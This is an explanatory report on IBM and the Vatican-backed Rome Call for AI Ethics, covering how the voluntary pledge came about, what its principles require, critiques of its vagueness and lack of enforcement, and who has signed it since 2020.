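# IBM and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

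## What the Rome Call is and how IBM came to sign it

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short voluntary pledge, with no legal force, on the development and use of artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that advises the pope, drew it up. The first signatories, in Rome on 28 February 2020, were the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and the Italian government, through its minister for technological innovation.

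The Rome Call contains six principles, from transparency to security and privacy, along with commitments on ethics, education and rights. Its overall aim is "algorethics", which means building ethical principles into algorithms from the start of their design. Rome Call's *The call* describes the purpose as a shared sense of responsibility among governments, international organisations and companies.

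Three days before the signing, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, told reporters that the document was a set of shared commitments that the Academy was proposing, not an official Academy text, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). Five years later, in an interview carried by Periódico Avenida (2025), he said that the Holy See promotes the Call but that it belongs to those who sign it. So the Call is not Church teaching, and a company that signs it is responsible for carrying it out.

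Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and former engineer who belongs to the Academy, helped to organise the Call. He told Tews (2025), in an interview for *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that the organisers chose "Rome" over "Vatican" because they wanted something non-denominational that everyone could accept. The ceremony took place on the Via della Conciliazione, in front of the Vatican but on Italian soil, though Benanti says the location was chosen for practical reasons.

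### Why a bioethics academy took up AI

The Academy turned 25 in 2019. Its traditional subjects were the beginning and end of human life: abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells. In a report for Fortune, *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, Kahn (2020) credits the Academy with shaping the Church's positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning.

The Academy turned to technology gradually. In 2017 it took up the protection of human life in a technological era. In January 2019 Pope Francis sent it an anniversary letter, *Humana Communitas*, asking its members to study "emerging and converging" technologies such as information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. The Academy devoted that year to the ethics of robots and the next to AI. Paglia told the press conference that the Academy was not giving up its older subjects.

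His argument for the new one drew on medicine, where a decision about a patient now combines a person's will with the output of algorithms. That makes it harder to foresee the effects and to say who is responsible. At the same event, Benanti said that the most accurate algorithms are the ones people understand least, and asked on what grounds, and how, anyone should let a machine choose who receives treatment. The Academy had already spent decades on the question of who may decide what about a patient's life. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) told the Academy that its original concerns were coming back in a new form because the life sciences increasingly relied on AI.

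Another reason Paglia gave was that "those directly concerned" had asked the Academy to deal with these issues. He did not name them at the press conference, but the history of the text suggests that he meant technology companies, especially Microsoft.

### From first contacts to a draft

The Washington Post (2024) traces the contact with Microsoft to a speech on AI ethics that Benanti gave in 2018, with a senior Microsoft representative in the audience. Horowitz (2024), in *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, describes what seems to be the same occasion but places it in 2017, at the Italian embassy to the Holy See. Benanti recalls that American technology companies first approached the Vatican in 2016 or 2017, which fits the earlier date better. In 2018 Benanti told Paglia that "something big is moving". Paglia was receptive because he already wanted to widen the Academy's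 remit beyond matters such as stem cell research. Soon afterwards Benanti's contacts at Microsoft asked him to help arrange a meeting between the company's president, Brad Smith, and the pope.

That meeting took place at the Vatican on 13 February 2019. According to *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (Dobush, 2019), Smith and Francis discussed the ethical use of AI and the digital divide between rich and poor nations. Benanti, who translated the technical terms, remembered that Francis did not at first understand what Microsoft did. The pope warmed to Smith when Smith took from his pocket a speech Francis had given about social media, with passages marked. The Academy and Microsoft also announced a joint prize for doctoral dissertations on AI and ethics, worth €6,000 to the winner. The Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported that Smith promised to attend the Academy's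 assembly in February 2020. Paglia later said that the idea of drafting an ethical, educational and legal charter for AI dated from 2019 and grew out of Microsoft's approach to him.

IBM appears in the record some months later, in the programme of a trip to the United States that the Academy published on 2 September 2019. The programme survives on Vincenzo Paglia's website as *Archbishop Paglia visits USA From September 2nd. Meetings with Microsoft and IBM* (2019). Paglia and a delegation that included Benanti were to spend a day at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond and then two days with IBM. On the first day with IBM they would discuss ethics and education in New York City. On the second they would visit the Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights and meet three IBM executives: John E. Kelly III, the executive vice president; Dario Gil, the director of research; and Christina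 Montgomery, the chief privacy officer. The Academy had already invited IBM to send a delegation to the 2020 assembly, so the two must have been in contact before the trip.

Kelly signed the Rome Call for IBM in 2020, the year he retired. Perry, in *John Kelly III '76, physics*, a profile from Kelly's old college, describes him as the company's second-ranking executive and a former head of IBM Research. Many in the industry call him the "father of Watson", after the computer system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! against human champions.

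In Reuters' *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM*, Kelly said the initiative grew out of concerns that Pope Francis had raised more than a year earlier. The main concern was whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the gap between "the haves and the have-not's". Kelly said Vatican officials were also worried about lost jobs, and he confirmed that they had met IBM at a research centre in September.

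Francis raised similar worries in public that same month. On 27 September 2019 he addressed a seminar organised by two other Vatican offices and attended by people from Silicon Valley companies, among others. He warned that robots used only to raise profits could put thousands of people out of work, that AI could spread false data and manipulate the opinions of millions, and that technical progress that worked against the common good would lead back to "a form of barbarism" (Francis, 2019, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar*). The speech, which press reports on the Call often quote, cannot have been the Call's starting point, because it came more than two weeks after the visit to IBM and seven months after Smith's audience.

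The people involved give different accounts of who approached whom, which matters for how one reads the pledge. Fabrizio Mastrofini, the Academy's media manager, said in Rome Reports' *Pope meets with Microsoft and IBM to push for ethics* (2020) that "companies like Microsoft and IBM" had contacted Paglia. Kelly credits the pope's concerns. America (2020) carried a Catholic News Service report that the Academy had invited the two companies to sign. These accounts can all be true, since a company could seek out the Vatican, find the pope already worried, and later be invited to sign the pledge that resulted from their talks. Benanti and Paglia both give good evidence that Microsoft sought out the Vatican, but the only evidence that IBM did so is Mastrofini's passing remark.

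McCormick (2020) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that IBM and Microsoft, two of the five first signatories, hosted representatives of the Academy and gave it feedback while it was writing the document. McCormick does not report what the companies asked for or whether the Academy changed anything as a result.

There is a decent case for consulting the companies. Paglia's central claim in his address at the signing was that appealing to ethics after a product is finished is "almost useless", and that ethics has to accompany research and design from the choice of projects onwards. On that view, the people who do the designing have to be consulted. But consulting IBM meant that it did not submit to a standard set by outsiders, so its agreement with the text is weaker evidence of a change in its conduct. Paglia seems to have anticipated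 this objection. At the press conference he said that the Academy was not entering exclusive industrial partnerships or sponsoring anything, and that it was going part of the way "without naivety" with companies that were willing to bear the costs. He also described those companies as "confirming their own practices", which is a modest requirement for signatories.

According to the Washington Post, the technology industry had public-relations problems and wanted the Church's seal of approval, while the Church, damaged by its handling of clerical sexual abuse, wanted to recover moral authority. Pullella and Dastin (2020), in *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation*, write that the Vatican aimed to influence the pioneers of new technology, whatever their religion. Benanti does not believe that the industry can regulate itself, according to Horowitz.

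### The signing on 28 February 2020

The Academy's general assembly ran from 26 to 28 February 2020 under the title "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health". Members met in private, and a workshop on AI and ethics drew 356 participants from 41 countries, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM, Microsoft, Call for Ethical Use of AI* (2020). The Rome Call was signed on the last morning at a public event, "renAIssance. For a Humanistic Artificial Intelligence".

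Francis was unwell and cancelled his appearance, so Paglia read his speech. In it, the pope supported the Call and described it as an important step. He also wrote that trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough, and that society needed intermediate bodies to express the ethical views of users and educators. This argument was in slight tension with the Call, which was a pledge by companies and set up no such bodies.

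Crux, a Catholic news site, reported the other speeches. Smith told the audience that the world needed the Church to be "a voice for humanity" in the debate. Kelly, who is Catholic, compared AI systems to a mirror because they learn what people teach them and take on people's biases. He also talked about IBM's work, including a new partnership with the Vatican-owned Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome. David Sassoli, the President of the European Parliament, said that "we cannot be late".

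Rome Call's *The First Signatories* lists five people: Paglia for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft, Kelly for IBM, Director-General Dongyu Qu for the FAO, and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation. Kahn's report in Fortune also lists five signers, but includes Sassoli and omits Pisano. The organisers say on the Call's own site only that Sassoli attended and gave an address. Their press release of the day, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), which they posted online later, agrees with this. So does the anniversary report by Vatican News (2021), which names the same five parties without the European Parliament. The mix-up is understandable because Paglia's address (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, thanked the Parliament, represented by its president, alongside the FAO for taking part.

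The public bodies also seem to have joined late. In January, Rome Reports listed only Microsoft and IBM as intending to sign, and Qu and Sassoli as attending. Three days before the ceremony, Benanti still spoke of three signatories: IBM, Microsoft and the Academy. Beforehand, then, the organisers presented the Call as an agreement between a Vatican academy and two technology companies.

### One set of principles among many

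Kahn counted the Vatican as the latest of many governments, companies and non-governmental groups to publish AI principles in the three years to early 2020. In February 2020 alone, the European Union issued a white paper on AI and the US Department of Defense adopted ethical guidelines. IBM had published its own principles in 2018. IBM and Microsoft also belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group with a set of principles for developers. Facebook, Google and Amazon were also members, but none of them signed the Call at its launch.

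Much of the content was familiar as well. Mind Matters (2020) quoted a Vox reporter, Rebecca Heilweil, who saw similarities to the EU's non-binding guidelines of 2019 and to principles that the Trump administration had released that January. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) made the same complaint within days of the signing and added that the pledge was not legally enforceable. Stuart Madnick, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, doubted that people who agreed on such words meant the same things by them. He told McCormick that perhaps nobody would object to transparency, but two people might have very different notions of it.

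Kelly thought the Vatican's approach was new. It had issued position papers before, including on the environment, but this was the first time he knew of that it had put out a definite set of guidelines about a technology. It was also "the first I'm aware of where they invited a big tech company" to sign. Kelly did not claim that the principles themselves were original, and nothing in the other accounts contradicts what he said about the Vatican. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution, thought the Church's involvement would have some influence because people in the industry, Catholic or not, were interested in what it had to say.

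IBM wanted the invitation extended more widely. In a Boston Globe article that spring, *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Kelly (2020) urged the leaders of the world's other great religions to join the effort, along with governments and "right-minded companies".

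## What the text asks of those who sign

A company that accepted Kelly's invitation would sign the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a document of a few pages with an introduction, three parts headed Ethics, Education and Rights, and a closing list of six principles. The three parts contain most of the specific demands. The undertaking comes at the end, where the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, defined there as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. Read strictly, the text records a signatory's wish to cooperate. It does not commit the signatory to making its own products meet the principles, and it sets no deadline, reporting duty or penalty.

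### Ethics, education and rights

The section on ethics starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People are born free and equal in dignity, and algorithms must not discriminate against them on any of the grounds in its Article 2, which include race, sex, religion, political opinion and property. To count as real progress, technology has to include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and protect the planet. The Rome Call mentions sustainable food systems in this context, a natural interest of the FAO. It also rules out any use of AI to exploit people but does not define exploitation.

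This part also demands that people know when they are interacting with a machine. That demand would be the easiest to check, because a company with a customer chatbot either tells customers that it is a chatbot or does not. The six principles do not repeat it.

The education section is mainly a programme for schools and governments. It covers curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, equal access to good teaching, and AI tools that help people with disabilities learn and work. Older people should have access to lifelong learning and still be able to use services offline. Besides digital skills, schools should teach pupils to work for the good of the community even when they gain nothing themselves. A technology company can help with some of this, for example by paying for courses, but it does not run the schools. None of the six principles mentions education, so it would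 be hard to show that a company had failed on this part of the Call.

The Rome Call comes closest to law in its section on rights, which describes values, principles "and in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable. It calls for new forms of regulation to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, especially for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights. Its only example is facial recognition. It does not ask for a ban or a moratorium, or say which uses would be unacceptable.

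The Rome Call also proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people should be able to understand an AI system's purpose and objectives and the criteria by which it makes decisions. The wording is cautious, saying that it will be "essential to consider some form of" this duty and that "we must think about" making the criteria understandable. Only one sentence sets a firm requirement, that AI systems must be able to give individuals information on the logic behind the algorithms.

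The Rome Call leads up to algorethics, which it also calls "ethics by design". To decide which principles to build in, it seeks a consensus among political decision-makers, UN and other intergovernmental bodies, researchers, universities and non-governmental organisations. The list omits companies, which is odd because IBM and Microsoft gave feedback on the document.

ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a podcast from the University of Notre Dame, dates the word "algorethics" to 2018, slightly before the Call, and presents it as a field of study. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, used it loosely for "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", which he hoped would reach technical solutions as well as public debate. Benanti's sense is more technical: in a speech quoted in Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023), he said that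 because algorithms work on numerical values rather than moral ones, people must create a language that turns moral values into something a machine can compute.

### Two versions of the six principles

The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican non-profit founded in April 2021, promotes the Call and distributes it as a booklet. The booklet, a later edition of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), reproduces the signed text and adds a preface and a one-page summary of the principles. The summary is stricter than the signed text in some places.

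| Principle | Text signed in 2020 | Summary in the booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | AI systems must be "understandable to all" |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit | AI systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act with responsibility and transparency | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
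| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | AI systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

The text and the summary differ most on transparency. The text's "in principle" can mean "as a rule", or that an explanation is possible in theory even if nobody can supply one in practice. The summary's "understandable to all" has no such qualification, and few complex systems could meet it. On responsibility, the text describes how developers should behave, while the summary states that somebody will answer for what the machine does. These are different requirements, because a developer can take every care and still leave nobody to answer for a bad outcome. On inclusion, the summary is weaker than the text. It reduces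 the aim that everyone should benefit to a ban on discrimination, which largely repeats the principle of impartiality.

The preface states that the signatories committed themselves to "request" AI whose sole goal is not greater profit or the gradual replacement of people in the workplace. The signed text never mentions profit. Its closest passage is a hope, in the introduction, that technology will support human beings and not gradually replace them. Even the preface's version is easy to satisfy, because a firm that automates jobs can nearly always name a second goal, such as better service. IBM signed the text and not the preface, which matters when judging its record on jobs against the Call.

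The organisers have also described the undertaking in stronger terms than the sponsors used in 2020. On Rome Call's website the third principle has become "Accountability", and signatories "commit to follow and comply with" all six. In a January 2023 press release, the Foundation stated that the Call "binds its signatories to comply with its principles". Rome Call's *Join Us* requires new member organisations to make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles and not to have acted against them. According to the Vatican (2024), Benanti presented the Hiroshima Addendum, a supplement to the Call that covers generative AI, in July 2024.

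### A refused loan

*Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, describes a podcast in which Benanti explains algorethics with the example of a machine that can grant or deny a bank loan. The example is a good test of the Call's text. Suppose a bank and the vendor of its AI system have both signed the Call. A woman applies to the bank for a loan, the system rates her a poor risk, and a loan officer relies on that rating to turn her down.

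The principle of transparency gives the loan applicant a fair claim to some explanation. The sentence about information for individuals seems to cover her, though "individuals" could equally mean the loan officer. Under the duty of explanation she could also ask what the system is for, since a system that predicts missed payments differs from one that picks out the most profitable borrowers. She wants to know why the system rated her badly and what she could change, but "the logic behind the algorithms" could mean a general account, that the system weighs income, debts and payment history. The bank may be unable to explain her rating, because the vendor keeps the workings secret or because the model is too complex to trace. The rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine may not help her, since she dealt with a loan officer.

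Responsibility covers both the vendor, which designed the system, and the bank, which deployed it. Neither can excuse itself by saying that it only sold or bought the software. Under the booklet's summary, somebody has to take responsibility, but the text does not specify which firm must answer to her if the rating was wrong, so each can refer her to the other.

This gap matters for IBM, which sells AI services to other businesses. At the signing, Kelly said that IBM did not "simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it" and that it made sure clients used it in ways that improved human experience. Kahn noted that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police the applications customers ran on its cloud services.

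The Call also gives her no right to appeal or to have a person review the decision. Patrick Roberts, a political scientist, considered a similar case in RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), in which an algorithm bars someone from a flight and nobody can explain why. He noted that people in the United States can usually appeal against no-fly lists. Human dignity, the Call's central idea, is not a right that anyone can enforce in court, though Roberts thought it implied that people should stay involved in consequential decisions. Francis went further than the text in January 2023, when he said it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. He was speaking of asylum seekers and did not say whether this applied to loans.

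Inclusion is harder to apply. The bank and the vendor must consider the applicant's needs, and everyone should be able to benefit, but no bank can lend to everyone. Presumably the vendor should think about people who hardly appear in its data, such as recent immigrants with no credit history, and the bank should keep a way to apply for people who are not online. The Call does not specify whether those people must take part in the design or whether the designers need only consider them. Its list of forbidden grounds for discrimination also includes property, which is a problem because lenders look at what applicants own to judge whether they can repay. The Call contains no test for separating fair uses of that information from unfair ones.

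The remaining principles raise smaller problems. The impartiality principle forbids bias without defining it, and the reliability principle sets no standard. The security and privacy principle protects "users", but in this case the user is arguably the loan officer, while the data belong to the applicant.

### Are the terms too vague?

Kahn raised several of these problems on the day of the signing. He noted that the drafters did not specify whether an algorithm must be explainable to its creators, its users, the people its output affects, or only some of them. The sentence about individuals partly answers this, but he did not discuss it. He added that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. He also reported the opposite worry, that a strict requirement to explain algorithms could delay useful applications in medicine, because some of the most effective ones are very hard to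 interpret. The drafters may have included "in principle" to avoid that problem, though it weakens the promise.

Madnick questioned whether people mean the same thing by transparency. In the loan case, the applicant, the bank and the vendor could each accept the principle and expect something different from it. Madnick told McCormick that there was probably no substantial agreement on most such matters, though he thought the Church might be able to focus attention on them.

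One reply is that critics expect the wrong thing from principles. According to *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), a rule ends further reasoning, while a principle leaves room for flexibility. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) explains that AI ethics took this approach partly from medicine, where deliberation often begins from high-level principles of care. A bioethics academy would find it natural. But medicine has ethics committees, professional bodies and courts to work out what a principle means in a given case. Under the Call, only the bank and the vendor would do that for the refused loan. The same paper also reports wide agreement among AI ethicists that focusing on high-level principles has been insufficient at best.

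In Rome Call's *Speeches*, Paglia modestly describes the text as a first attempt to set out ethical criteria with common values and a contribution to a common language. The six principles can serve that purpose even if they cannot settle a particular case.

### From principles to designs

Even when a principle is precise, developers still have to turn it into software. Octavian Machidon, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, studied that step for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on social media, video sites and online shops. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) treats the Call as a fundamental initiative but concludes that algorethics is "necessary but ultimately inadequate".

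Part of Machidon's argument concerns which human values engineers should build systems to follow, since people in different cultures disagree. He discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, to aim for values that have broad and stable support instead of looking for moral truth. Machidon objects that fairness would then mean different things in different places. The same objection applies to the Call, whose drafters also rely on consensus.

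Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which builds in unstated values that are hard to change later. Machidon prefers newer techniques that let people adjust a model's behaviour while it is running, but he finds no standard way to evaluate whether any of these methods produces an ethical system. The loan vendor would have the same difficulty. It would have to decide, for example, how large a gap between two groups' refusal rates to tolerate, and the Call offers no figure or procedure for doing so.

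His last objection is that social media platforms are unlikely to adopt safeguards voluntarily, because they earn money by keeping people engaged. That objection applies less clearly to a bank, which has its own reasons to want accurate ratings. Machidon would add regulation, research across disciplines and education to technical work. The Call's parts on education and rights already include much of this, so his criticism applies more to the six principles alone than to the whole document.

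The Call's organisers accept that the practical work is still to be done. Benanti told Tews in July 2025 that it was "very different to make it operational" for different parts of the world. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, who succeeded Paglia at the Pontifical Academy for Life, said in the Academy's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) that stating abstract principles was not enough and ethics had to be translated into practice.

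### Enforcement and ethics washing

The Next Web objected that the drafters encouraged regulation without proposing any mechanism for it or any restriction on facial recognition. Critics saw corporate codes of this kind as "ethics washing", in which a company publishes principles to ward off government rules instead of changing its conduct. The Next Web called for practical mechanisms, independent oversight and openness about decisions. It cited Microsoft, which said its ethics committee's advice had cut off "significant sales" but gave no details of the technologies involved.

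In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies that held them accountable, and that "specificity is critical". Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers. The term "ethics-washing" in the Axios report comes from the journalist Karen Hao, not Whittaker. Hao had used it a year earlier about AI guidelines in general.

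The charge of ethics washing does not fit the wording of the Call very well, since the Call asks for new regulation. The charge may fit the motives of some signatories, but the text is not evidence of their motives. The complaint about oversight is stronger. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers the year to October 2023, lists a university summit, new signings, promotional videos and a study of AI in migration, but describes no checks on what signatories do.

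In 2020, Paglia called the signing "a starting point". He said it committed companies to real costs in developing and distributing their products, but he gave no amounts and no way to verify them. In 2023, he described algorethics as "an orientation and guide" and not "an instrument of containment" (Piccione, 2023, *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*).

Benanti gave a fuller defence in the interview with Tews. Because the document is a call, he said, "it's like a cultural movement", and its real success will come when nobody needs it any more. He and his colleagues wanted a cultural effect, and on that view it is a mistake to judge the Call as a compliance scheme. The Vatican does write binding rules elsewhere. In Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, Benanti describes Vatican City's own AI guidelines, in force since 2025, as a "normative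 act" that binds its administration.

This is a reasonable defence of the text, but it is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's statement that the Call "binds its signatories". If the Call is a cultural movement, signing it shows support for its aims but reveals little about a company's products. *AI Confesses Without Penance*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that the voluntary ethics frameworks AI companies have signed tend "to bend with political winds".

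The Call's promoters have conceded much of the critics' case. When Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, a joint declaration stated that "voluntary regulation is insufficient" because technology is advancing so quickly and widely. It called for international rules to make AI more transparent and to get developers to follow clear ethical principles. Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) attributed the declaration to the experts, academics and religious leaders at the ceremony. Rome Call (2023) attributes it more precisely to representatives of the three bodies that promoted the event: the RenAIssance Foundation, the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. IBM and Microsoft attended but did not issue it. In the Rome Call press release, IBM's Dario Gil said the company was proud to reaffirm its commitment to the Call, but he did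 not mention regulation.

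## Who has signed since 2020, and the Call's place in Vatican work on AI

By January 2023, when Gil reaffirmed IBM's commitment, the Call had a separate body to recruit signatories, the RenAIssance Foundation. Pope Francis established it on 12 April 2021 as a legal person under Church law, with its seat at the Pontifical Academy for Life. The chip maker Qualcomm, in a press release about signing the Call, describes the Foundation as the Academy's "instrumental entity", meaning that it carries out part of the Academy's work. The Foundation promotes the Call and supports research on how new technologies affect human life. The Academy's president, Paglia until 2025 and now Pegoraro, also heads the Foundation, and Father Andrea Ciucci is secretary general of both.

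### How joining works

Organisations sign the Call and individuals endorse it. The RenAIssance Foundation sometimes writes of organisations "endorsing" the Call, but its website lists signatories and endorsers separately. The *Endorsers* list names about twenty people, most of them academics. They include the director of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University and a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. An endorsement does not bind the endorser's employer, so the presence of the head of the Infosys Knowledge Institute, part of an Indian technology company, does not make Infosys a signatory.

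According to the Rome Call's joining page, the Foundation is looking for organisations with a record of concrete action and the size and credibility to speed up work on AI ethics in fields such as health, food safety and education. In practice it also admits small groups, such as a reference group on faith and the life sciences at the Canadian Council of Churches, which applied and became a signatory on 15 October 2024. Its reasons included the rapid spread of brain-computer interfaces, service robots and AI weapons.

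A new signatory undertakes "to report the initiatives undertaken according to the principles of transparency and accountability", to promote the Call among its partners, and to give it visibility. In return, it joins a network and appears on the Call's website. The Foundation does not specify a format for the reports, who receives them, or whether anyone publishes them. It mentions no audit or penalty and lists no evidence that an applicant must supply. A company that did nothing after signing would break its commitment. However, the Foundation sets no reporting deadline, so outsiders could not tell this from a missed due date.

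It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers IBM. The text Kelly signed in 2020 contains no such duty, and the Foundation that now asks for reports did not exist then.

### Universities and religious leaders

In October 2022 the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, hosted a summit for universities on the Call. Universities matter most to the Call's section on education, since they would teach many of the courses it asks for. They also train many of the engineers who would have to practise algorethics. The organisers' statements are vague about how many universities have joined. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* refers to "countless universities around the world", and the press releases for later signings refer to "numerous" ones.

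The organisers gave the Call a non-denominational name in 2020, and from 2023 they sought broad support by inviting other religions to sign as religions. The Holy See Press Office (2023) announced that Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz would join Paglia at the ceremony on 10 January 2023. Sheikh Abdallah heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and chairs the United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council. Weisz is a chief rabbi who sits on the governing council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The photograph that the FAO published afterwards shows Paglia and Weisz with the Forum's secretary general, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, instead of Sheikh Abdallah. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh may have signed in his place.

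Paglia connected the event to peace as much as to technology. According to the RenAIssance Foundation (2023), he said the signing reflected an urgent need "to build paths of peace, mutual respect, dialogue and community". In spring 2024 Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and the most senior bishop in the Anglican Communion, also gave the Call his support. Vatican News (2024) reported that Paglia welcomed the "inclusion" of the Anglicans.

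The largest religious event took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Academy organised it with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The organisers chose the city for its history, and *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the announcement from the Holy See Press Office, describes it as a testament to "the consequences of destructive technology and the enduring quest for peace". The signing took place in the Peace Memorial Park.

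According to the Holy See Press Office, the event involved eleven religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders signed alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco sent senior representatives, and IBM renewed its commitment at the event (IBM, 2024). Francis did not attend but sent a message asking participants to show that they were united in wanting "a proactive commitment to protect human dignity" (Catholic News Service, *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*). Paglia, who read the message aloud, hoped that AI would become "a driver of peace and reconciliation among peoples" (Christian Today, *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*).

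The organisers then cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, added that leaders of all the major religions had signed, and concluded that the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet". This does not follow, because most religions have no single head who can sign for all their members, and a believer who has never heard of the Call has not agreed to it. The signings do show that leaders from very different traditions could accept the same six principles. That is useful evidence against the suspicion that the Call is Catholic teaching under another name, but it is also consistent with the worry that the principles are broad enough for almost anyone to accept.

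On the second day the organisers also issued a Hiroshima Appeal, separate from the addendum on generative AI that Benanti presented there. The Appeal, which adds no requirements for software developers, repeated that AI should serve only the good of humanity and the planet and urged the international community to end all armed conflicts immediately.

Some of the religious partners have continued to share the principles. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (June 2026) lists all six and credits the Academy with developing them. Its wording mostly follows the booklet, including the line that AI systems must be "understandable to all". People who learn about the Call through these discussions therefore read a stricter promise on transparency than the one IBM signed.

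### Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce

Three more large American technology companies have signed the Call since 2020. Religious leaders can give its principles authority, but they do not build the systems the principles would apply to.

Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of the networking equipment maker Cisco, signed on 24 April 2024 and met Francis privately, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. In a statement for the occasion, Cisco described AI as a source of "vast opportunities, but also new challenges" and cited its nearly 40 years of building networks. In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Paglia valued the company for its expertise in infrastructure and in protecting AI data and systems. He hoped to combine "the already present corporate commitment" with the Call's principles.

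Qualcomm followed on 13 June 2025, when its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, signed at the Academy. Amon said the company was "reinforcing our commitment" to reliable and secure AI, and that the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles". He also mentioned respect for privacy and minimising harm, but not explaining a system's decisions or preventing bias.

Sabastian Niles, president and chief legal officer of Salesforce, signed on 27 October 2025. Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage their customers, and it now sells AI agents for the same purpose, called Agentforce. In the press release from the Pontifical Academy for Life, Niles said that signing meant "deepening Salesforce's commitment to building trusted and ethical AI" at every stage from development to use. He added that people and AI agents had to work together "responsibly, transparently, and with purpose".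 Pegoraro said that a company like Salesforce could build ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage.

Amon and Niles both presented the Call as support for something their companies were already doing. Neither named a product that would change, a practice that would stop, or a date. This matches Paglia's description of the first companies in 2020 as "confirming their own practices", but it falls short of the "concrete commitments" that the Foundation now requires. The companies may have made more specific promises in private, but those would be of little use to customers.

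The principles also apply very unevenly to the three companies. Cisco's networks and Qualcomm's chips carry or run AI systems that other firms designed, so neither company can usually tell a rejected loan applicant why a model rated her badly. Salesforce is closer to such decisions because its agents can deal directly with a client's customers. The Call's requirement that people know when they are interacting with a machine applies to those agents with little interpretation.

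### Who joined in 2026, and who has not

No large technology company appears to have signed in 2026. The RenAIssance Foundation's most recent additions come from civil society. On 29 January 2026 it posted entries for the Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Muslim organisation. In late 2025 it added the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute and a school, the Ursuline Academy of Dallas. The Roya Institute (2026) presents its signature as part of its work on human rights and against discrimination. Such groups mostly use AI or campaign about it, so they can apply the Call when choosing what to buy but have little control over how AI is designed.

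Among the leading developers of general-purpose AI models, Microsoft and IBM have signed the Call, but there is no sign that Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic has. When Salesforce signed in October 2025, the Academy named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had signed before it. Salesforce was still the latest corporate signatory on the RenAIssance Foundation's home page in early December 2026. The organisers mark each large company's signing with a ceremony and a press release, so they would very likely have announced it if any of the other five had joined.

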